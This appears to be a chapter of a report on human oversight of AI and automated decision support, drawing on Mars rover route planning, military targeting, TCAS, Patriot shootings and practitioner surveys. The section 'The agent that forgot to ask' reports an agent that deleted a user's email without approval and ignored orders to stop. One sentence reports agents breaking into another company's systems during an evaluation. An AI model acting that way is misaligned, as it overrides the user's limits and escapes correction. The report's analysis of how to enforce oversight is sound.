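A Nuro engineer left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. The agent used a score to judge whether each experiment had helped, and nothing reached the company's main code until someone accepted it. This work is easy to verify and undo, unlike a message to a colleague, even when the stakes of the message are low.

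The automated check became the default for most individual users in August 2026. A month later, Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported how much of its own research the company had handed over to Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should also be able to see how well people oversee agents inside AI companies, and describes a plan to give outside evaluators access to verify Anthropic's safety practices. Until such evaluators publish their own figures, most evidence about agents at work comes from the companies that sell them.

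### Planning for rovers on Mars

Nobody can steer a Mars rover as it moves, because signals take about twenty minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. Engineers plan a drive, send the commands and learn the result later, so all human review has to happen before the rover moves.

NASA has used planning software under these conditions for more than twenty years. Scientists working with the Spirit and Opportunity rovers, which landed in 2004, asked for more photographs and measurements than a rover could fit into a day. People judged which observations mattered most, and a program called MAPGEN built schedules within the limits on time, power and equipment. A human planner could accept a schedule, ask for a different one or move activities around. If the planner moved one activity, the program shifted others to keep the schedule within the limits.

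People continued to plan the drives. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that human drivers had done this work for 28 years. They study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, at which the rover takes up new instructions. On December 8 and 10, 2025, the Perseverance rover instead followed waypoints that Claude had proposed, driving 210 metres and then 246 metres. The route passed through several checks, which Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes in more detail:

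1. Engineers gave Claude images from orbit, data on slopes and lessons from years of driving rovers. Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples.
2. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.
3. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover. This modelled more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands would work with the rover's software, predict its position and look for hazards.
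4. Human drivers reviewed the route. They had photographs from the ground that Claude hadn't seen, which gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor. They divided the route more finely at that point.
5. Engineers sent the plan to Mars. Perseverance also has its own navigation system, which steers around obstacles between waypoints.

The checks catch different kinds of error. When Claude reviews its own route, it can find a carelessly placed waypoint, but it is likely to repeat any misreading of the orbital images. The simulation is independent of Claude, but it can test the route only against the terrain that engineers put into it. The drivers had new information and used it to change the plan. The change concerned sand, the hazard that permanently trapped Spirit in 2009.

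NASA JPL describes Claude's route as made "without the input of human route planners". That is true of the route Claude proposed, but the drivers made small changes to it for the final plan, so Claude, like MAPGEN, provided decision support.

Two successful drives are little evidence of reliability, since a planner whose routes failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. These drives also followed the corrected route, so they don't show how Claude's original would have performed. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time. This is worthwhile only if they keep the simulation and the drivers' review, because no one is nearby to free a stuck rover.

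A county could copy much of this arrangement by running an AI's evacuation plan through a traffic simulator and then showing it to someone who has just spoken to crews on the canyon road. It would be harder to match the time NASA has and the quality of its simulator. NASA can leave a rover parked while engineers argue about a sand ripple, and it can test its simulation against years of drives.

### Military targeting and supply

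Armies have much less time than rover drivers, and their mistakes can kill people. The US military's best-known AI decision support system is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence reports, images, the positions of friendly units and other data. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes its use in "fires", the military term for attacks with artillery and missiles.

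The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test didn't go especially well. By 2022, the system was central to the corps's targeting. A team of 20 could do work that had taken 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences for Maven.

Most of the saving came from staff no longer having to collect reports from separate systems, compare them and type the results into another system. A person still approves attacks, and Maven then automatically sends the target information and the order to the artillery unit.

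The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 measures labour but not accuracy. Some of those 2,000 people were probably checking information as they passed it on, and a clerk who retypes a target's coordinates may notice that they point to a hospital. Automation removes the clerk's typing errors, but it also removes the chance that the clerk will notice someone else's mistake. A fair comparison would need the number of wrong targets in both years.

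Keeping human approval in the process also becomes harder as the other steps get faster. If staff take ten hours to prepare a target and a commander takes 30 minutes to review it, the review is about 5% of the total time. If software cuts the preparation to one minute, the review becomes about 97%, and anyone who wants to go faster will try to shorten the review next. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list pressure to cut people and time from decisions among the risks of these systems. They also warn that officers may check information less because they assume the software has already checked it.

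Their ammunition example is a proposal for a system that doesn't yet exist. If Maven lets artillery units fire faster, they will also run out of ammunition sooner. Planning a delivery currently takes four steps:

| Step | How staff do it now | What the proposed software would do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast what units will need | Estimate from planned targets and the pace of fighting | Use the targets already in Maven |
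| Find out what they have | Collect reports that are often incomplete or inaccurate | Update stock levels in near-real time |
| Order ammunition | Check the figures and write the order by hand | Keep a draft order ready for a commander to review and send |
| Plan the delivery | Coordinate vehicles, routes and crews | Produce a delivery plan in minutes |

Military supply planning is a good candidate for decision support because much of it resembles the scheduling that parcel companies do. Staff can check a delivery plan against known stocks, vehicles and roads, but the plan also depends on accurate data. If a unit reports 200 shells when it has 20, the software will produce a plan that fits the reported figure but leaves the unit without enough ammunition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see access to reliable data as a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

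They make a similar proposal for planning air strikes, which takes 72 hours under current doctrine. Matching aircraft, crews, weapons and refuelling tankers to a list of targets now seems to take 12 to 18 hours, and they think software could cut this to a few hours, including review. They would leave the choice of weapon and the detailed tactics to experienced people, because they doubt AI can do those reliably.

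Better software could also strengthen some checks. Planners often keep target lists in separate spreadsheets, and someone working from an old copy may not know that a site has moved to the no-strike list. A shared, current list would prevent that mistake, which a reviewer with the old copy could not catch however carefully they read it.

Commanders and emergency managers can use the time they save to act sooner or to examine the plan and its alternatives for longer than they could before. If a planner cuts the time needed to draft an evacuation plan from an hour to five minutes, an emergency manager could use 15 of the 55 minutes saved to call crews on the road and still send the order 40 minutes earlier.

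### Automation that people already accept

Some high-stakes systems leave people little or no say, and few object. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks signals from nearby aircraft. If it predicts a dangerous approach, usually 15 to 35 seconds away, it issues an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise change vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate their instructions so that the two aircraft don't both climb.

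TCAS is formally an advisory system because in most aircraft a pilot carries out the manoeuvre. But pilots aren't supposed to weigh its advice against other options. International rules require them to follow it even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite, a conflict that contributed to the Überlingen collision in 2002. The only general exception is when following the advice would endanger the aircraft. The software therefore chooses the manoeuvre, and the autopilots of some Airbus aircraft can now carry it out as well.

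Since 2014, many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried software that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot. The software doesn't ask for approval because the pilot may be unconscious. It waits until almost the last moment when it can still save the aircraft, so that it doesn't interfere with a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

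Electricity grids have relied on automatic action for even longer. A protective relay measures current and voltage on a line or equipment. If the readings indicate a fault, such as a tree touching the line, the relay triggers a circuit breaker that disconnects the affected line or equipment, often within about a tenth of a second. A control-room operator couldn't read the alarm in that time. On many lines, the breaker soon closes again, because faults from lightning often clear by themselves.

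The same control room uses decision support for slower problems. Software repeatedly simulates the loss of each important line or generator and warns operators if any one failure would overload the rest of the grid. Operators then decide whether to change how much power each plant produces or postpone maintenance on a line. Whether a problem is handled automatically or by operators depends largely on the time available.

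These systems all have little time to act, a narrow scope, and verification before use. TCAS can change an aircraft's vertical path but can't choose a new destination, and a relay can disconnect equipment but can't plan tomorrow's power supply. This narrow scope lets engineers verify the systems thoroughly. They can describe an encounter between two aircraft with a few quantities, such as distance, height and speed, and simulate huge numbers of encounters. Grid engineers calculate how each relay should respond to different faults, choose its settings and test the equipment.

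| System | Time to act | What it can do | Testing before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Tens of seconds | Direct a change in vertical speed | Large numbers of simulated encounters |
| Protective relay | A fraction of a second | Disconnect a line or piece of equipment | Fault calculations and equipment tests |
| The town's AI planner | Minutes to hours | Alert any zone, at any time, by any route | A few past fires and an uncertain simulator |

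These conditions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. A relay can misclassify a heavy load as a fault and disconnect the line. The power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. Each relay has a narrow scope, but together they can black out a region, so engineers have to test how the relays interact as well as how each one works.

A short time to act doesn't justify automatic action unless the other two conditions are also met. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that since the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators activate that mode. Time is short, as it is for TCAS, but identifying an aircraft as hostile is harder than measuring its height, and a missile is harder to call back than a climb is to reverse. The operators' decision to activate the mode is therefore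 an important check on when and where the software may act alone.

A county could automate one small part of its evacuation on similar terms. Suppose a street of 60 homes lies just below a ridge, and a fire that crosses the ridge could reach it in ten minutes. If two heat sensors on the ridge both detect fire, the software sends that street a prewritten order to leave by a fixed route. The county would test the sensors and the route beforehand, and a false alarm would send 60 households on an unnecessary drive. The decision whether to send the western half of the town through the canyon is different, because the manager may have an hour to make it, it depends on roads and people that no sensor measures, and nobody has rehearsed it for this fire.

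## Accidents and near misses

Records from everyday use rarely show what a person knew when they approved or refused something. Accident investigators try to reconstruct this, sometimes to the second, so their reports show how a check works when time is short and the danger is real.

### The officer who rejected a missile warning

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at its command centre near Moscow. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, so an American attack seemed conceivable.

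According to RFE/RL, Petrov had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command. The rest of the chain, DePastino writes, ran through headquarters and the general staff to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who would approve any retaliation. Petrov therefore had no power to launch or forbid a strike. But his superiors would first hear of the alarm from him, and he would report it as either an attack or a malfunction.

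Petrov had only minutes, and later recalled being unable to move to pick up the phone. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017) gives two reasons to doubt the warning: Petrov's training had described an all-out assault, not five missiles, and Oko was too new to trust completely. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. Real missiles would have come into the radar's view only some minutes after launch, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first and became stronger as time passed. Petrov judged the warning false. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for a launch, according to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013).

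Petrov described his judgment as a gut feeling, but the reasoning behind it was sound. Suppose that on any given night the chance of an American attack was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. An alarm would then have about a 1% chance of being real. If false alarms were ten times as likely as real attacks to show only five missiles, that chance would fall to about 0.1%. Petrov knew what an attack ought to look like, which the satellite software apparently didn't take into account.

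Petrov's decision to disregard the alarm is the best-known example of why a person should be kept in the loop. It's a good example, but people sometimes make too much of it. His superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so nobody knows whether his decision prevented a war. An officer willing to disregard orders because an attack looked too small might also have dismissed a real attack that started small.

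### The controller and the collision alarm

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, the collision-avoidance system described in the previous section. Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and radio traffic in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

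| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | An air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's captain obeys |
| 33 | A pilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS says to climb; the commander answers that the controller is guiding them down |
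| 29 | The controller repeats the order, then places the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right, when it is on the left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew radios that it is descending on TCAS advice; the controller doesn't hear this |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster, and the same pilot objects again |

Both aircraft lost about 1,100 feet, which kept them at the same height until they hit. All 71 people on board died.

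The Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead of the software, although the controller had less information than the software. The controller was working alone at two screens, on two radio frequencies, because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on the controller's screen, which the controller didn't know, and had also cut off the main phone lines. Another controller, in Karlsruhe, saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried to call, but couldn't get through.

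The crew had little chance of working out which instruction was right. It was dark, and the aircraft were closing at more than 360 metres a second, too fast for either crew to avoid the other aircraft by sight. They could have settled the question if their training had drilled into them that TCAS coordinates its instructions. An order to climb meant that the other aircraft was probably receiving an order to descend. The controller could not see either TCAS instruction.

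The rules didn't make clear whether the crew should follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but the operator's rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The BFU named the controller's late order and the crew's descent against TCAS as the immediate causes, and also blamed the contradictory rules and the staffing in Zurich. Three months after the accident, it recommended that TCAS take priority over a controller, which is now the rule.

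Such a rule makes sense for any plan whose parts depend on one another. If the town's planner sends one column of cars down the highway and another through the canyon, a deputy who diverts the second column because of an old road report can trap both. Überlingen is weaker evidence against human review in general, because the controller gave a competing order without knowing about the TCAS instruction and so never reviewed it. The BFU also recommended developing a way to transmit TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

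### The Patriot shootings

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. A person must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. As it began to descend, its path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that one was coming straight at them. They queried the target's transponder, which should identify a friendly aircraft, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired.

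The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists what had gone wrong before that minute. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The Patriot unit hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The unit's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the sky. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, covering missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have.

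Waiting would have been the most useful check. The British board of inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. Both findings can be true because the procedures didn't give the crew an effective way to find out that the software was wrong.

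On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Accounts of the shooting differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's official finding that one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre. The command centre and then a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

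*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, investigated the shootings. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system could fire. On April 2, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the jet.

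These two accounts don't establish whether anyone ordered the launch. In the official version, several groups agreed because they shared an error, like the doctor and the AI who rely on the same faulty scan. In Hawley's version, the standby setting was the check, and the officer removed it without realising. Hawley's version is especially worrying for anyone designing an approval step. A county could have the same problem if its manager thinks a button marked "prepare alerts" only queues them, when pressing it authorises the software to send them.

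Accounts of who was to blame also differ. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, and calls this hindsight bias because the board knew the outcome when it judged the evidence. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed out that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. When real threats are that rare, as they were in Petrov's case, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the alarms false.

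The automation did work against its intended targets. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the incoming missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board still recommended giving operators more control. After the second shooting, the Air Force went further and prohibited Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley points out that this effectively took them out of the war, since permission would often arrive too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the delay did no harm.

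Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. A general who asked for Hawley's help described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that if the crew is poorly trained, a system with a human supervisor is in practice fully automatic. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an Army investigator who read it after the shootings said it had predicted everything.

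*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot shootings and other military accidents back to how armed forces buy and develop software. One case is the 2017 collision between the USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, a kind of cause that an inquiry can easily miss if it starts with the operators.

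### The target lists in Gaza

The Patriot crew had a minute for one target. Disputed reports on the war in Gaza describe more deliberate planning, in which officers approved a great many targets and spent much less than a minute on each.

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported for the magazines +972 and Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. The account relies on unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence. According to a passage in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers had sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the system's lists and didn't have to examine the intelligence behind them. One source described acting as a "rubber stamp" and spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man.

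Fortune (2024) repeats two more of the reported figures, up to 37,000 people on the list and an accuracy of about 90%, but could not verify the sources' accounts. If both figures are right and the accuracy applies to the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer spending 20 seconds on each person could approve all 37,000 in roughly five working weeks. At 20 minutes each, it would take about six years. Checking the target's sex could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian whom the software had mistaken for a fighter.

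The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and denies that the database is a list of people the military may attack. Under its rules, an analyst must examine the evidence independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then assesses the expected harm to civilians in each case and decides whether to strike. In its earlier reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

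Much of the reply describes what the rules require, which doesn't show what officers did. An officer under pressure could finish a required independent examination in 20 seconds, though that possibility doesn't make the reporting true. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them, but argues that the evidence points to a greater concern with speed than with accuracy. The most useful records would be the time spent on each target, the share of suggestions that analysts rejected, and a later review of a random sample by people who hadn't seen the software's answer. Unlike the Überlingen and Tornado cases, this one has no independent official finding.

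In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, published in +972, Ben Daniel (2026) alleges that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The military says it assesses every strike individually, which directly contradicts this. The allegation still illustrates a general danger, which is that a signature on each target can make a campaign look carefully reviewed even if nobody had time to review it.

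### The agent that forgot to ask

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, wrote on the social network X that an AI agent had deleted email from Yue's inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model operate a person's accounts. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action without approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent started deleting messages. Yue sent orders to stop from a phone, but the agent continued until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down.

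Yue's explanation was that the agent had lost the instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. When a session outgrows that limit, the agent's software replaces the older parts with a summary, a step known as *compaction*. The real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the instruction to wait didn't survive it. The agent still had the task of clearing the inbox, but no longer had the condition attached to it. (This is Yue's own account, and there was no official investigation.)

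Yue appeared to be in the loop, but the approval step existed only as a sentence in the agent's working text. Such a sentence can be lost whenever the text is summarized, so the risk grows with each summary, as the risk of failure does with each step of a long plan. The rules that Yang and colleagues added to requests greatly reduced errors in the experiments described earlier, but they can help only while they remain in the software's working text.

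A rule enforced outside the model doesn't depend on the model retaining an instruction. Yue could have given the agent an account that could read and label messages but not delete them. Or a separate program could have held each deletion in a queue until Yue approved it. Either measure would have blocked or delayed the deletions even if the agent had lost the instruction. The off-switch also needs to work outside the model. Cutting off the agent's access to the account takes effect whatever the model does, whereas a message telling the agent to stop depends on how the model interprets it.

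In the town, the manager shouldn't rely on typing "don't send anything until I approve it" at 5 p.m., because by 9 p.m. the planner will have read hundreds of traffic and weather reports. The alert system should instead accept an order only with a code that the manager enters separately and the planner can't see.

An outside rule covers only the actions its designers thought of. For example, a block on deletion wouldn't stop the agent from forwarding a private message to the wrong person. The barriers can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation.

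### What a case can prove

One well-documented accident is enough to prove that a particular kind of failure can happen. Accidents have shown that an agent can forget an instruction to wait, and that a trained crew can fail to notice when its screen is wrong. Experiments can miss such failures because researchers have to think of them first, and few would probably think to combine a disabled warning, a broken phone line and a sleeping colleague.

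Estimating how often a path leads to an accident requires a count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong, which is rarely available. The Patriot shootings have one. Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft on 2 of about 41,000 sorties, or 0.005%. By Hawley's count, those were also 2 of the 11 times the units fired at what they took to be a missile, or 18%. The first figure is more useful to a pilot planning a flight, and the second to an operator about to fire. There is no comparable figure for Yue's inbox, because nobody has published how many agents compacted an instruction to wait and then waited anyway.

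Accident reports also leave out the cases where a check worked. Suppose a county receives 100 harmful evacuation plans and a manager stops 90 of them. The county will have ten accidents, all from plans the manager approved. Someone who read only those ten reports would conclude that the manager was useless, because the 90 stopped plans would leave at most a few lines in a log. Petrov's case has the opposite bias, because it became famous for turning out well.

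A county can still turn each case into a drill. In one, it can send the planner reports until the planner's software has to summarise them, then check whether the planner still waits for approval. In another, it can give a manager and a deputy conflicting orders and 40 seconds to choose, then check whether they know which order to follow.

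## What practitioners say they want

What practitioners want from AI matters because staff who don't trust an AI planner may switch it off during a real fire, even if it did well in every drill. In surveys and interviews, most people who plan for a living want AI to gather information, forecast and draft, and want a person to make the decision. The evidence for this preference is weaker than it looks, because few of the studies asked directly about AI acting alone. Software engineers, who have more experience with AI agents than most, already let them do a lot without approval.

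### Emergency managers

*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations, including governments, non-profits and universities. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, ran the workshops and interviews between December 2025 and March 2026. Officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns first named their most important functions and their hardest problems. Later workshops brought in other experts and produced a list of 40 ways AI could help.

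Participants most often valued help with situational awareness, knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. They mentioned uses in planning about half as often. One rural manager described constantly filtering "white noise" to find what partners needed to know, and another participant complained about flipping through a 120-page plan during an incident.

| Part of the job | What participants would give to AI | What people would still do |
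|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation | Forecasts, summaries of reports, analysis of aerial images | Make the decisions that rest on them |
| Planning | Drafts, searches of old plans, lists of triggers for action | Check the output, as an experienced planner does in one jurisdiction |
| Public warning | First drafts, translation, some steps in sending alerts | Approve notifications |
| Administration | Grant paperwork, email, budget work | Handle whatever needs a manager's judgement |
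| Help for survivors | Call-centre support, faster registration for aid | Deal with people in person, especially over housing |

The right-hand column rests on less evidence than the middle one. The workshop questions covered where AI would help most, what stood in the way and how to choose between products, but not whether AI should ever act alone. Greenberg and Anderson list "human-in-the-loop" among the principles that experts considered essential, but they don't report how many experts held it or how strictly. One city is building dispatch software to automate "human-approved notifications", which could mean that a person approves each message or that someone approves the wording in advance and the software sends it.

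Participants also listed their criteria for choosing an AI product. Performance came up most often and cost second, while the risk of error or misuse came eleventh out of 14. (Someone who asks how well a product performs is partly asking about errors, so this needn't mean that they were careless.)

For *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 emergency managers from different parts of the United States and sorted 136 specific uses of technology into seven categories. The list shows strong demand for help, but not how much authority managers would give the software. Route planning, for example, could fit almost any of the ten levels of automation, from listing available roads to ordering people to use them.

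*To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study, reports on workshops with American emergency managers. They worried about bias, relying on AI too much and systems that don't show how they reach a decision. They insisted that AI must supplement human judgement and not replace it when lives are at stake. This is the clearest statement of that preference among emergency managers, but it is so general that a manager could agree with it and still let software send a prewritten order to a single street threatened by wildfire.

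The preference may also be hard to act on. Greenberg and Anderson cite a finding that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. If a town's only emergency manager must approve every alert, no alerts can go out while that manager is asleep.

Managers may not be able to buy what they want, either. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), a companion to Greenberg and Anderson's report, cites a count by the research organisation RAND of 1,179 AI products for emergency management from 717 companies. Products for responding to disasters, including evacuation support, are the most common. Products for preparing for disasters are the least common, although preparation takes up much of a manager's time.

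### Military planners

Evidence on what military planners want is much more limited. *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, describes a project for the UK's defence laboratory that tried out two AI planning aids in early 2024. Two former military planners used them to work through the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily.

The first tool listed the groups with an interest in a given campaign issue and what each might want. It identified groups the planners hadn't considered and prompted a lot of "what if" discussion. The second tool suggested changes in the situation that the campaign would need to bring about. The planners found some of its ideas new and useful, but others seemed irrelevant or too obviously derived from the final goal, and they spent extra time working out where those had come from.

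Turner and colleagues suggest that the planners trusted the first aid more because it did an analyst's job, while the second did the planners' own. Professional pride could explain the difference in trust, but the second aid also lacked some of the data it needed, so the planners may have noticed that its advice was worse.

The project can't show that military planners reject autonomy, because they weren't offered an autonomous system. The researchers decided beforehand that planners would lead and AI would support them, reasoning that this kind of planning depends on experience and creativity and that no plan is simply correct. Both planners also belonged to the research team and knew the Sicily scenario extremely well, and team members stood in for parts of the software that didn't yet work. The trial is useful for designing a planning aid, but it doesn't establish what military planners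 in general want.

### Doctors and patients

For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each. All had used an AI system at work for at least three months. Six were doctors. Their software suggested diagnoses or marked suspicious areas on scans, and they made the final decision themselves. One radiologist called humans "still the gold standard".

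The doctors mostly asked for help checking the AI. The same radiologist wanted the software to warn when it might miss a bleed, for instance because the images were too coarse or taken at an unusual angle. Several participants wanted to see which alternatives the AI had considered and why it had rejected them. A confidence score wasn't enough for them, because they were trying to avoid a serious mistake as well as find the most likely answer. Experts wanted short signals they could compare with their own view, while less experienced staff needed longer explanations to learn from.

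An evacuation planner could meet similar requests by showing the manager that its smoke data is six hours old and that it rejected the canyon route because of a single report. The manager would then know which crew to phone. Interviews can't show whether such information helps people catch more errors, but unlike a general demand for "human oversight", these requests are at least aimed at the detection rate.

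Patients may not want the same things as doctors. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) examines advance care planning, in which people record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 lay people aged 40 or over told an AI agent about their values and then considered five scenarios of serious illness. For each scenario, they decided whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart before seeing what the agent would have chosen for them.

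Some participants wanted such an agent to ask questions that would help them work out their own wishes, or to prepare families for hard choices. Others wanted it to speak for the patient, with a person signing off. Another idea was a legal proxy that would defend the patient's wishes even against relatives who disagreed, with relatively little human control.

The wish for a more independent agent makes sense given the alternative. Six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them, so requiring a human decision could leave the choice to a stranger. Sim and colleagues also cite evidence that human proxies misjudge a patient's wishes in about a third of cases.

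### Software engineers

Some software engineers review an AI's plans every week. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners from their own professional networks for 30 to 45 minutes each. The interviewees put more effort into planning when a feature was large, the system was unfamiliar or the component was sensitive. For small changes, they often let the AI agent start without a plan because planning could slow them down.

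When they did ask for a plan, six of the ten skimmed it, limited their time on it or skipped past it. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change later or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the finished code line by line. Another barely reviewed the code because they had already seen the plan. Either habit is defensible alone, but if one engineer on a team relies on the code review and another relies on the plan review, a fault could get past both.

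Some faults would have been hard to spot even with careful reading. One engineer described a plan whose design was impossible because it ignored a limit on network connections, documented deep in another team's wiki. Another mentioned rules that existed only "in someone's head". A plan can look complete while omitting a fact that makes it unworkable, such as a locked gate on an evacuation route that nobody mentioned to the planner.

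Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that marks each assumption in a plan and shows whether it rests on evidence from the code, an outside source, a future test or nothing. Reviewers can reject an assumption, comment on a line or add a condition that the finished work must meet. Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, on software they had never seen.

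With Waypoint, more of the changes participants asked for concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned how the plan looked. They reported feeling more in control and more ready to accept the agent's work, but they took longer. The tool raises *c* in the review inequality, so it is worth using only if it raises *d* enough to compensate. Feeling more in control doesn't show that it does, and Felder and colleagues cite earlier research in which reading a plausible plan increased people's misplaced trust.

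### Workers and executives in general

Asking people whether they trust AI hides differences between tasks. A nurse might welcome software that fills in forms but object to software that decides who gets a bed. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 survey in which Stanford researchers asked about each task separately. The researchers rated 844 tasks in 104 occupations on a five-level Human Agency Scale, which runs from full automation to tasks where human control is essential. Lee and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that workers have coherent preferences, which vary with the task, the worker and the setting. They also cite workshops in which 54 knowledge workers from seven industries expected generative AI to do menial work under human review.

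Surveys of executives come mainly from companies that sell research or advice, so their results call for more caution. In KPMG's *Q4 AI Pulse*, a survey of 130 leaders, 60% restricted agents' access to sensitive data without human oversight, and nearly half kept a person in the loop in high-risk work. Cybersecurity Dive reports another KPMG survey in which 43% of businesses had identified high-risk uses in which agents may not act autonomously, and nearly 60% planned to have employees validate every agent output.

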